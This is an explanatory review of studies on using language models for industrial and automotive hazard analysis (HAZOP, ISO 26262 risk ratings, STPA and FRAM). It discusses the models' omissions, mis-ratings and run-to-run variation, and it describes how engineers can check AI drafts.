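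When a model working from a P&ID lists a procedure as a safeguard, it can only assume that the procedure exists, because the drawing normally shows little about what operators do. The reviewer has to find the procedure in the plant's own documents and ask the operators whether they follow it. Otherwise, the row may appear to have protection when it has none, and the team may not ask for a trip. Gemini listed the most safeguards, 1.79 per deviation, but that figure doesn't show how many would work.

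### Whether a second run finds the same hazards

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different worksheet the next time. *From hallucinations to hazards*, a 2026 review in the journal Safety Science, includes a pilot study that ran safety-critical scenarios three times. According to SynergenOG's summary, the models' success rate in responding could stay stable while their hazard-identification scores shifted between runs, and their causal reasoning was poor and unpredictable. SynergenOG doesn't give the scores, so its summary is evidence that the variation exists but not of how large it would be in a HAZOP.

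Testing a model only once can miss this kind of variation. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference*, borrows an idea from reliability engineering and gives a model the same prompt many times to find failures that a single answer might not show. A company could run a HAZOP tool repeatedly on the same section of a plant before buying it.

Repeated runs can also recover some missing rows. If a model lists a hazard in 60% of its runs, one run misses it 40% of the time, but three independent runs all miss it 6.4% of the time. However, the extra runs give the reviewer more invalid rows to reject.

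The overlap between two runs gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose the first run lists 30 valid hazards, the second lists 28, and 21 are on both lists. The second run found 21 of the first run's 30, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all valid hazards, there are 28 / 0.7 = 40 in total. The two lists together contain 37, so both runs missed about three.

This estimate is probably too low because it assumes that the runs are independent. A hazard that the model always misses is absent from both lists, so it does not affect the overlap. An independent check by engineers would give a better estimate.

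### The tools companies can buy

Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur (2024), in *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools*, reviewed 18 commercial products and found only two that used AI. Ten were templates for people to fill in. Another six added libraries of guide words, typical causes and past scenarios, but could not identify a hazard that wasn't already stored. The review was based on demonstrations, trials and conversations with the providers, so it is a good guide to what the tools do but does not measure how many hazards they miss.

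One of the two AI products, Kairos HAZOP Assistant, traces a failure through the P&ID using a model of how each piece of equipment works. Prices started at $5,000 a month. Users were generally positive because it left them more time for work other than data entry, but they still needed experienced people to interpret complex scenarios.

The other, HAZOP AI, uses a language model. Salus Technical, a process safety firm in Aberdeen, had a working prototype by August 2023 (Wylie, 2023, *AI Tool for Hazard and Operability Studies Launched*). The firm's founder describes the trial in *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* (Jamieson). His team built the tool in five days. Users typed in the equipment, chemicals and operating conditions, and the software returned similar past incidents, questions for the HAZOP meeting and a partly completed worksheet. The model could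 use only what the user had typed and the firm's own database, and it worked in small steps with a check on the results.

Jamieson reports that some hallucination always remained. The model sometimes gave a failure that was not credible, or a conclusion it could not have reached from the information it had. He calls the problem minor but gives no error rate, and he is describing his own product. More than 150 companies signed up for a free trial. Many users sensibly wanted evidence that the tool worked across a range of applications before using it. Having to type in every piece of equipment was the biggest obstacle, because it took a long time and introduced more errors.

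Elhosary and colleagues also report that users complained about hallucinations and inaccuracy in HAZOP AI. They note that its accuracy fell when the process differed from the three examples provided with the tool: a condensate storage tank, an offshore well test and a three-stage separator. A very different process would be outside the tool's applicability domain.

These products may have improved since. SynergenOG reports that HAZOP AI's goals now include reading P&IDs and pointing out missed items, but treats these as product claims that buyers should test on their own processes.

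Better prompts may also help, and Lee and colleagues recommend work on them. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) tried several prompting techniques on a portable system for producing drinking water. They split the task into steps, had the model reason through each one and gave it worked examples. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Fulford and colleagues present the method as support for early hazard identification, and still urge caution.

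### What models leave out of laboratory hazards

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides more evidence about omissions, although it covers laboratory work instead of process plants. It tested 19 models on multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety and on 404 realistic scenarios. GPT-4o answered up to 86.55% of the text questions correctly. But when models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, the best score was 67.85%, from GPT-4o-mini.

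On a separate test of predicting consequences, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 85.85%. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the gap suggests that models are better at completing a worksheet row once the hazard is given than at identifying the hazard.

The models omitted more in some categories than in others, averaging 70.31% on the most common hazards but 56.35% on the most likely incidents and 52.91% on improper operation, meaning mistakes by the people doing the work. A reviewer should therefore search separately for human errors, such as adding chemicals in the wrong order. Elhosary and colleagues describe a similar gap in an earlier computer-aided tool, whose library of causes left out operating errors and maintenance.

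GPT-4o-mini ranked first because it listed more hazards than the other models, which gave it more chances to match the reference list. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini consistently did better than GPT-4o-mini. Most models did better with longer lists, but going from five hazards to ten helped less than going from three to five. Asking for more hazards is therefore an easy way to find some of the missing ones, but the benefit soon shrinks.

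Giving a model reference material does not always help either. In LabSafety Bench, a standard method of retrieving relevant documents for the model often made its performance worse. Jamieson expects that linking language models to databases will improve HAZOP results substantially. The databases in a HAZOP tool may be better suited to the task, but a buyer should ask for test results with and without the databases.

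### The four models are old

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and newer models are much better at many technical tasks, so the 19% to 37% range is probably too pessimistic for a current model. However, nobody appears to have published a test in which experts judge HAZOP rows from the leading models of 2026. Wu and colleagues' SAFARI tests frontier models, but on hazard analysis for cars.

The closest evidence is a case study in *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026), in which agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 designed an ammonia plant and drafted its HAZOP in four sessions, at a recorded cost of about $12. No HAZOP team has reviewed the draft. Schweidtmann says controlled studies of HAZOP and other tasks are in preparation.

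The paper shows shortened versions of two rows about the plant's furnace, and they are good in some respects. In the first, a temperature controller reads too low, so the burners overheat the furnace tubes, which may rupture. The row lists the controller's own high-temperature alarm but does not count it as protection, because the alarm is part of the loop that failed. The alarms at Buncefield failed for this reason. The agent also recommended an independent trip. In the second row, a fan failure lets hot gas escape, and the safeguards include an interlock that shuts off the fuel automatically.

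The first row also contains a mistake that a reviewer should catch. It lists another safeguard, in which the same temperature controller adjusts the pressure controller. Unlike the alarm, this safeguard has no note that it does not count. If the temperature controller reads too low, it will call for more heat. Schweidtmann used the two rows to illustrate how the plant's files fit together, so we cannot infer from them how often such mistakes occur in the full study.

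Newer models also have not removed the variation between runs. Schweidtmann notes that two runs of the same brief give different designs.

### Human teams miss hazards too

A supporter of AI drafting could reply that human HAZOPs are also incomplete. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) reports that industrial accident investigations have found hazards that review teams missed. Fatigue is part of the reason. According to the Government of Western Australia's *Human factors in the HAZOP process*, meetings can last days, and the mental effort makes a team more likely to miss something. Repeating a study seems to help. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) found that teams at Indonesian oil and gas plants identified safeguards better when they revalidated earlier studies.

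This evidence shows that human teams miss hazards, but it does not provide a percentage to compare with a model's. Calculating one would require a complete list of a plant's hazards, and Siddique points out that before a plant or machine is in use, nobody can verify that an analysis has found them all. Accident records reveal only the missed hazards that have caused accidents. An expert worksheet is also an imperfect standard, because if a model finds a real hazard that the expert overlooked, the extra row lowers the model's precision.

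The reply is a better argument for supplementing the human analysis with an AI one than for replacing it. Suppose a team finds 80% of the hazards and a model finds 60%. If their omissions are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. If everything the model finds is also on the team's list, they still miss 20%. The benefit depends on how different their lists are, so the team should make its list before it sees the model's draft.

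### Checking the rows, then searching for gaps

A reviewer can check each row of a draft against the P&ID and the plant's documents. The errors in the last column come from the invented reactor.

| Part of the row | What to check | Error this would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | The guide word makes sense for this pipe or vessel | "High level" in a pipe that is always full |
| Cause | The equipment exists, and its failure would produce the deviation | A cooling valve that fails open and overheats the reactor |
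| Consequence | It goes as far as the harm and assumes that no safeguard works | "High temperature alarm sounds" instead of a burst reactor |
| Safeguard | It exists, acts in time and does not rely on the part that failed | A trip that uses the same faulty thermometer as the controller |

Software can do part of this work. In the ammonia project, automated checks compare equipment tags across the drawings, the HAZOP and other files. To test the checks, a separate AI session planted 12 faults in the project without seeing the rules they use. The checks caught four of them, including a trip that shared its transmitter with the control loop. They missed a valve changed to fail open, because no rule covered it. The reviewer should therefore check for herself which way each important valve fails.

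The search for missing rows has to start from the plant instead of the draft. The simplest step is to give every deviation a place in the worksheet. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes software that creates a slot for every required combination in another kind of hazard analysis. The language model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot silently skip one. A HAZOP of a plant divided into 12 sections, with four parameters and four guide words, would have 12 × 4 × 4 = 192 slots. The model could mark combinations that make no sense, such as "reverse temperature", as not applicable.

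A full set of slots does not guarantee a full set of causes. The slot for high reactor temperature might contain a cooling failure but not a faulty thermometer or an overdose of catalyst. The reviewer can look for these gaps in several ways:

- **By equipment.** Cross off each valve, pump and instrument on the P&ID that appears as a cause in the worksheet. Then ask what would happen if each remaining item failed, and whether the crossed-off items could also fail in another way.
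- **By activity.** Go through start-up, shutdown, cleaning and maintenance with someone who does the work.
- **By past accidents.** Compare the worksheet with accidents at similar plants.

Even this search can miss hazards caused by interactions between parts that are all working as intended. The worksheet should therefore state what the team has not examined. Taylor argues in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* that analysts should know which types of hazard they have not investigated as well as which ones they have found.

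A plant can also test how well its reviewers find gaps by removing ten correct rows from the draft before the review. If a reviewer notices six of the missing rows, she finds roughly 60% of omissions of that kind. The test cannot measure how well she would find a hazard that neither the model nor the person preparing the test had thought of.

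## When AI also rates the risk: 3,000 car-safety cases

Many hazard worksheets also rate how serious each hazard is, and the rating determines how much work follows. In car engineering, a high rating requires stricter design, more testing and more independent review, while the lowest requires only ordinary quality control. If an AI draft gives the wrong cause for a hazard, a later test may still expose the mistake. A rating that is too low is more dangerous because it removes some of those tests.

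### How a hazard gets its rating

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. In its hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and make three judgements:

| Judgement | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S): how bad the injuries could be | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal |
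| Exposure (E): how often cars meet the situation | E0: practically never | E4: more than about 10% of driving time |
| Controllability (C): whether the driver or others could avoid the harm | C0: generally yes | C3: fewer than 90% of drivers could |

Together they determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. QM, for "quality management", is the level below A and requires no special safety measures. The standard sets the levels out in a table, but adding the class numbers gives the same answers. If any class is 0, the hazard is QM. Otherwise, S + E + C = 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, and anything lower is QM.

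Wu and colleagues describe a car that is slowing down at an urban intersection, travelling at 40 km/h, when it produces drive force the driver did not ask for. A pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 m ahead. Experts chose S3 because a collision could kill, E4 because the situation is common, and C1 because nearly all drivers could still avoid the collision. The sum is 8, or ASIL B. The result depends heavily on controllability:

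| Controllability | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Not needed | QM |
| C1 (the experts' choice) | 8 | ASIL B |
| C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| C3 (an AI model's choice) | 10 | ASIL D |

Choosing one class too high would create extra work for the company, while one too low would take the hazard from B straight to QM and remove all the special safety measures.

Controllability is hard to judge because it depends on details such as the road surface. If the driver takes one second to react and then slows the car by 5 m/s every second despite the unwanted drive force, the car stops in about 23 m, well short of the pedestrian. On ice, where it might slow by only 2 m/s every second, it would need about 42 m. Icy roads are also less common, which lowers the exposure, so engineers have to rate them as a separate case.

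### Nine models on 1,000 test cases

The intersection case is one of 3,000 in SAFARI, a set drawn from real HARA workshops in the car industry. The cases all involve unintended drive force but differ in road, weather, speeds and other road users. Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. Each prompt included three similar cases with their answers. The researchers used two versions of the prompt, one for only the result and one for written reasoning followed by the result. A fixed rule turned the model's three classes into an ASIL, so every wrong ASIL came from a wrong class.

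The models were very good at naming the people at risk. All nine scored above 0.95 out of 1 when they answered without written reasoning. But this was probably the easiest part of the task, because the input already listed the other road user and whether the car had a driver.

The models did much worse at describing the hazardous event. The best score for getting the chain of causes right and fitting it to the situation was 0.200, equivalent to 1.8 on the original 1-to-5 scale. Another AI model did the scoring, and its scores closely followed those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 answers. A best score of 0.200 does not support Wu and colleagues' statement that the models generally did well at describing hazardous events.

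The ratings were also poor. The best macro-F1 for ASIL was 0.261, from GPT-5.5 without written reasoning. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. These F1 scores are based on hazards instead of words. For ASIL C, precision is the share of hazards the model rated C that are truly C, and recall is the share of true C hazards that it rated C.

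Suppose two people rate the same 100 hazards. The first rates every hazard QM. The second makes more mistakes, but each is off by one level. This person rates 30 QM hazards as A, five A hazards as B, two B hazards as C, and one C hazard as B.

| True rating | Hazards | First person: correct | First person: F1 | Second person: correct | Second person: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM | 70 | 70 | 0.82 | 40 | 0.73 |
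| A | 15 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.36 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.67 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Overall | 100 | 70% | 0.21 | 62% | 0.62 |

The first person is right more often but misses every hazard that needs safety measures, and only macro-F1 reflects those misses. GPT-5.5's macro-F1 of 0.261 is not much higher than the first person's, although SAFARI has a different mix of ratings from this example.

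### Written reasoning made low ratings more common

Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the most dangerous error much more common. Across the nine models, the share of ASIL A, B and C cases wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

A company that compared the two prompts by accuracy could easily miss this. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy in assigning the ASIL rose from 23.7% to 53.3%, the highest in the study. The cases are skewed towards QM, so a prompt that makes a model choose QM more often can raise its accuracy even as the model misses more of the serious hazards.

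Written reasoning also lowered the macro-F1 for severity and controllability in all nine models, but it helped eight of them estimate how long a fault can last before it leads to a hazardous event, which is a numerical question. The ratings may be low because a model writing at length about a near-collision finds more ways for the driver to avoid it, though Wu and colleagues did not test this. The economics exam in *Wrong and More Confident*, where explaining improved the answers, is therefore a poor guide to risk ratings.

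### A few fixed rules as a comparison

Wu and colleagues also wrote simple rules that don't use AI. The rules assign S3 for any pedestrian or cyclist, and otherwise base severity on the difference in speed between the two vehicles. They assign C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within a safe distance limit, and C0 otherwise. Exposure depends on the type of road, with a deduction for bad weather or poor visibility.

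These rules reached a macro-F1 of 0.171 for ASIL. Of the 18 combinations of nine models and two prompts, the rules scored higher than five on ASIL, 12 on severity and 13 on controllability, but lower than all 18 on exposure.

The rules are too crude to use for real ratings. They never produce a C1, and if 33 m counts as a safe distance, they would give the intersection case a C0 and a QM rating. A model that only matches them on controllability is therefore not much help to an engineer.

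Wu and colleagues found two recurring errors in the models' analyses: misjudging controllability, as at the intersection, and leaving out details of the situation. In one case, the experts described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle that had been 33 m ahead. The model described a straight road and did not mention the distance. Both details affect controllability, because a downhill slope lengthens the braking distance and 33 m gives the driver time to react. However, the scenario as printed in the paper does not mention a slope either. If the model's input also left it out, the experts had information that the model did not.

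### How far the result extends

The study covers only one malfunction. Models might do better or worse on failed brakes or a steering fault, where drivers have different ways to respond.

The reference ratings are also judgements. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. If they agreed 90% of the time on each of severity, exposure and controllability, and disagreements on one rating were independent of disagreements on the others, they would agree on all three in about 73% of cases. A model that matched the reference in three-quarters of cases might then be about as good as a second engineer. The models' best accuracy, 53.3%, is well below that.

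The true level of agreement between engineers may be lower, because these two were reviewing existing ratings rather than rating each case independently. The study also did not ask engineers to rate the cases from the same short descriptions the models received, so it is unclear how much of the models' error came from missing information.

The results apply to general-purpose models given short prompts, which is how a busy engineer might use them. A system designed for the task would probably do better. Wu and colleagues set aside 1,600 cases for training but did not train any of the nine models on them, and they did not test a system that could use other software, such as a braking calculator. Training might help most with exposure, because a model could learn how often the engineers think each driving situation occurs.

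### Ratings for factory machines and household products

Results for factory machinery look much better at first. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, had ChatGPT assess a motorised gate, a driverless transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a printing press. Machine builders use a scale from a to e to rate how reliable each safety function must be. As with cars, the rating depends on severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm, but each factor has only two classes.

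Iyenghar reports that 85% of ChatGPT's first ratings were correct, although the figures for the four machines average about 81%. The task was also easier than SAFARI's. The prompts included the main hazard and sometimes the right safety functions, and the correct ratings came from a published report that may have been in ChatGPT's training data.

The accuracy then rose to 100%, but this is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT rates risk, because the experts had the correct ratings in front of them and kept prompting until its answers matched. An engineer assessing a new machine has no correct ratings to check against. The experts also came from a safety consultancy where Iyenghar works, and they judged the quality of the results themselves.

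In the second round of prompts, the experts asked ChatGPT to reassess the risks with certain safeguards in place, and it lowered a rating from d to c for three of the four machines. This corrected the gate's rating, which had been too high, but it made the previously correct ratings for the transport vehicle and the printing press too low. Without the reference ratings, nobody could have told from ChatGPT's answers which change was an improvement.

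The transport vehicle shows why safeguards can mislead a rater. The rating determines how reliable the vehicle's stopping system has to be, so the rater should assess the risk as if the vehicle didn't have that system. Otherwise, the rater could give a low rating because a vehicle that stops for people rarely hits anyone, and that rating would allow a less reliable stopping system. ISO 26262 applies the same principle to cars. An engineer who uses AI for ratings should therefore ask for them before mentioning any safeguards.

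Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked 13 safety professionals to judge ChatGPT 3.5's analyses of household products such as hammers and fire extinguishers (*How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*). The analyses listed the ways each product could fail and scored each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe, how likely and how hard to detect it is.

The professionals gave 24 assessments. They rated the completeness of the failure list as good or better in about 79% of them. They were much less satisfied with the scores, rating them poor or fair in 54% of assessments for severity, 70% for likelihood and 65% for detection. One said the numbers seemed "too severe and too common". Another thought ChatGPT's severity score of 5 for poor drainage in a dehumidifier was too low, because the fault could flood a house.

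Scores that are too high can also do harm, because analysts multiply the three scores to decide which failures to deal with first. If the right scores are 5, 4 and 4, the product is 80. Adding two points to each raises it to 252. If most failures on a list get inflated scores, the dangerous ones no longer stand out. Collier and colleagues also warn that the same prompt can produce different scores on another day.

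The study used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old, and a small sample of 13 people. Its results still match SAFARI's finding that a model can do the descriptive part of an analysis well and the rating badly. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared AI-written hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements with those of experienced engineers, and also sees models as an aid to documentation and sharing knowledge rather than a replacement for expertise.

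The studies differ on the direction of the errors. Most complaints about ChatGPT 3.5's scores were that they were too high. In Iyenghar's study, the ratings fell once the prompt mentioned safeguards, and in SAFARI the number of low ratings depended on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. A company therefore can't correct an AI's ratings by raising them all one level.

### Letting the AI decide what gets checked

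Suppose a company's engineers check every hazard that the AI rates ASIL A or higher, but only one in 20 of those it rates QM. The design contains 100 hazards that should be ASIL C. If the AI wrongly rates 39.2% of them QM, as the models did with written reasoning, the engineers will check about two of those 39. The other 37 will go into the car without the safety measures they need. At an error rate of 10.8%, about ten would be missed.

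Even if the engineers checked the remaining 61 hazards perfectly, it would make no difference to these 37. It is safer to use the AI's rating to add checks but never to remove them. A rating that is too high then wastes some time, while a hazard rated too low still gets the checks it would have had without the AI's rating.

If the engineers can't check every QM rating, they should start with the hazards the AI rates S3 and QM. An S3 hazard can be rated QM only if its exposure and controllability ratings add up to 3 or less, or if one of them is 0. Each of these QM ratings therefore depends on a claim that the situation is rare or that people can easily avoid the harm, and an engineer can examine that claim directly.

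This search misses hazards whose severity the AI has also underestimated. Ordinary software can find some of them by applying a severity rule to the original scenario. The simple rule in Wu and colleagues' comparison rated severity better than 12 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Software could use it to send every case with a pedestrian, a cyclist or a speed difference of at least 30 km/h to an engineer, whatever rating the AI gave it, but the rule is not good enough to set the final rating.

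## Hazards that arise between the parts: chatbots attempting STPA and FRAM

Engineers must identify a hazard before they can rate it. Some of the hardest to identify lead to accidents in which every part of the plant works as designed, because there is no broken valve or false reading to make anyone think of them. Safety engineers have methods for finding such hazards, and several groups have tested whether chatbots can use them.

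### A reactor in which nothing breaks

In a hypothetical reactor holding 2,000 kg of liquid, a feed controller adds a chemical that reacts at once and gives off 1 MJ of heat per kilogram. To save water, a cooling controller bases the flow of cooling water on the feed rate in the day's recipe, which is 500 kg/h.

The plant is behind schedule, so the operator raises the feed to 800 kg/h. The feed controller delivers exactly 800. The cooling controller still uses the recipe's figure and removes 500 MJ of heat an hour, which leaves 300 MJ to warm the liquid. If warming a kilogram by 1°C takes 3 kJ, the batch needs 6 MJ per degree, so its temperature starts to climb at 50°C an hour.

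A team that studied this reactor one pipe at a time could miss the problem. On the cooling pipe, the guide words "less flow" would lead them to a stuck valve or a failed pump, but here the flow is at its setting. On the feed pipe, "more flow" would lead them to a high temperature, and they might list the cooling controller as the safeguard. A good team could still catch the error by asking where the cooling controller gets its value for the feed rate, although none of the guide words prompt that question.

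Shared services can cause similar trouble. Suppose the reactor has one valve that shuts off the feed and another that starts emergency cooling, and each fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both valves fail together one time in 10,000. But if both need compressed air to move, and the air supply is down 0.1% of the time, they fail together about one time in 900. A worksheet that treated each valve as an independent backup for the other would understate the risk 11-fold. (Designers often fit a spring that moves the valve to its safe position when the air fails.)

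The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, was an accident of this kind. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes how operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene when the liquid began to react with the catalyst and give off gas. The liquid level in a separation vessel rose too high, and an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out of it. The system worked as designed, but closing the line also stopped the gas from escaping to the flare. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

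Leveson also cites a comparison at a fertilizer plant, where an expert HAZOP team had produced 436 actions. The team missed the need to cut off a seal-gas valve when a unit called the methanator tripped, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. The case is good evidence that experts can miss an interaction, but it doesn't show how often they do, because the fire had exposed the gap before the comparison began.

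### STPA in four steps, and FRAM

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards like these. It treats safety as a problem of control. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four steps of the method, which would go as follows for the invented reactor.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is that an explosion hurts someone. A hazard is a state of the whole system that could lead to the loss, such as "the reactor is too hot for the cooling to control". "The cooling valve fails" does not qualify, because it describes only one part. As *RL-STPA* (2026) notes, the analysts also set the system's boundary at this step.
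2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram has an arrow for every command and every piece of feedback. The operator commands the feed controller, which moves the feed valve. The recipe informs the cooling controller, which moves the cooling valve. No arrow runs from the measured feed to the cooling controller, so the diagram makes the gap visible.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. The table below does this for "increase cooling".
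4. **Work out how each could happen.** *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes two kinds of scenario. The controller may issue an unsafe command or fail to issue a needed one, for example because its feed rate is out of date. Or it may issue the right command to no effect, for example because the valve has no air.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example for "increase cooling" |
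|---|---|
| Not given | The feed rises and the cooling stays the same |
| Given when it does harm | Extra cooling during start-up stalls the reaction, so unreacted chemical builds up and may later react all at once |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The cooling increases only after the reaction is out of control |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The cooling returns to normal while unreacted chemical remains |

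The team can then write a requirement, for instance that the cooling controller must use the measured feed rate. The method produces a lot of paperwork. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios, so engineers would like a language model to draft them.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from everyday work. *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?* (Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, 2025) explains that analysts list the functions that people and machines perform, describe how each one varies, trace how the functions are linked, and look for ways to manage the variation. Each function can link to others through six aspects: input, output, precondition, resource, control and timing. At the reactor, operators sometimes raise the feed to catch up, and technicians sometimes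 clean the cooling-water filter, which briefly reduces the flow. Either may be harmless alone, but analysts using FRAM would ask what happens if both happen on the same afternoon.

### What the chatbots produced

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber ran one of the first tests, within months of ChatGPT's release. They described three versions of a water heater and asked 78 questions, such as whether a command given too early could overheat the water. They judged about 11% of the words in the answers to be part of an incorrect statement for the simplest heater, and about 36% for the most complex one.

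In one answer, ChatGPT correctly said that opening the inflow valve too early would not overheat the tank, but wrongly added that the valve does not affect the temperature of the water flowing out. Incoming water cools a hot tank. An analyst who accepted the explanation along with the answer might never ask what happens if the valve closes while the heater is on.

In 2024, Charalampidou and colleagues tested ChatGPT with the newer GPT-4. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that about half of its outputs were correct, and point out that each prompt contained only one control action. For the reactor, such a prompt would include "increase cooling" but not the feed, so connecting the two would be hard even for a very capable model.

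Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a picture of the whole control structure, along with the losses and hazards, and they report high accuracy. But they left the first two steps of STPA, which set the scope, to human engineers. They also took their test case from the public STPA handbook, so the model may have seen a worked answer in training. And they counted an output as incorrect if it was irrelevant to the system or hallucinated, which does little to measure what the model missed.

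Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out both STPA and FRAM on their own. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept closer to the requested format. Neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its answers to earlier prompts. Failing to follow up is a serious fault because each step of these methods builds on the one before. In the reactor example, the arrow missing from the diagram in step 2 explains the unsafe action in step 3. A model that didn't use the diagram could still list "cooling not increased", but would probably attribute it to a stuck valve.

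John Thomas, a co-author of the STPA handbook, uploaded the handbook to ChatGPT and asked it for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite (*Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, 2024). ChatGPT answered with component failures, such as a malfunction of the thermal control system. A correct hazard would be that the satellite enters an unstable orbit. After about two hours and 22 rounds of expert correction, ChatGPT had produced two acceptable hazards, compared with three on the list from earlier human analysts.

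Thomas estimates that a beginner needs 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part of the method and 10 to 20 minutes to do it. He tried only one system and deliberately used simple prompts, so a skilled user might have reached the same result sooner. His main worry was that most of the wrong answers would look reasonable to people without STPA training, who have the most to gain from a draft.

### The claim that people with ChatGPT can beat experts

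The most favourable result comes from Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*. They tested ChatGPT on automatic emergency braking in cars and on a system that adjusts electricity demand, and compared three ways of working with it:

- The experts send one brief request.
- The experts use ChatGPT repeatedly, but information flows in only one direction.
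- The experts use it repeatedly, and information flows both ways.

ChatGPT without expert intervention was too unreliable. With more interaction, Qi and colleagues conclude, the combination "may outperform human experts" working alone.

Qi and colleagues used expert analyses that other researchers had already published as their baseline, and these did not set a very high standard. One of the two hazards in the braking analysis is an inadequate, late or missing sensor signal. By Thomas's criterion, this is a component fault and not a state of the car, so the experts had made the same mistake ChatGPT made with the satellite. Some of the improvement may also have come from more people re-examining the system, which would help with or without a chatbot.

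The comparison also stopped at unsafe control actions, because the published braking analysis went no further. It therefore did not test ChatGPT on the fourth step, in which the analysts would discover that the cooling controller was using an old feed rate. The result supports using ChatGPT to add to an expert's list of unsafe actions, but not relying on it to explain how those actions happen.

Prompts written specifically for STPA made the answers more relevant but less comprehensive. A company could easily mistake this for a pure improvement, because a reviewer notices that irrelevant rows are gone but not that useful ones are missing too.

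### A hospital scan with no way to move the patient

Sujan and colleagues asked Google Bard to build a FRAM model of an emergency CT scan in an English hospital. Bard listed eight functions, from requesting the scan to documenting it. The list looked sensible but left out moving the patient from the emergency department to the scanner. A researcher who knew how the hospital process worked noticed the omission. When told, Bard added three functions: requesting a transfer, assigning a porter and transporting the patient.

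In a second test, on aircraft that enter a runway when they shouldn't, the researchers had only limited knowledge of air traffic control. ChatGPT listed 14 functions between landing and take-off. The list includes checking in passengers but omits waiting short of the runway until a controller gives permission to enter, the step that fails in many of these incidents. It also puts take-off clearance before taxiing to the runway. Sujan and colleagues warn that gaps can go undetected when the analyst does not know the system, and this list seems to be an example.

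Bard also left many "orphans", which are aspects of one function that link to no other function, such as a signal that no function receives or a resource that no function supplies. A considerable number remained even after Bard was told to remove them all. The free drawing software for FRAM marks orphans in red, so a reviewer can find them without knowing much about the system, but it cannot identify functions that were left out of the model.

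### What newer models may have overtaken

These studies used older models, from GPT-3 to the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini available for a paper published in 2025. Newer models can read diagrams and work with much longer documents, so they are less likely to forget an earlier step or ignore the required format. They would probably need fewer rounds than Thomas's 22 and have lower error rates than those from 2023 and 2024.

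In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were given the same instructions, and Claude listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system while GPT-4o listed 45. The longer lists are not necessarily better, and no safety engineers outside the project scored either model's lists.

Developers are also building more specialised systems. *Domain-specific large language model-driven risk analysis of battery energy storage systems* (2026) describes a language model that generates a FRAM model of a battery installation. The researchers convert the FRAM model into a network of probabilities and check the result against recent accidents. Checking against accidents is a stronger test than judging whether the output looks sensible, but it only covers hazards that have already caused an accident.

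A better model would still not know about the reactor's air supply if nobody had mentioned it.

### A tool that analyses itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* proposes that an AI hazard-analysis tool should also examine its own design. Researchers at Iowa State University and their colleagues treated their own STPA tool as the system to be analysed. Its controllers include the language model, the software that checks the output, and the engineer. One unsafe action is emailing a report that still contains errors. The researchers produced 21 principles for writing an analysis, such as not inventing safety standards, and eight for running the tool, such as logging every use of the model.

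The researchers then had different models analyse the tool and counted how many of the principles appeared in the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered 18 of the 21 and all eight. The researchers conclude that coverage is limited by the model's ability, not by the wording of the principles.

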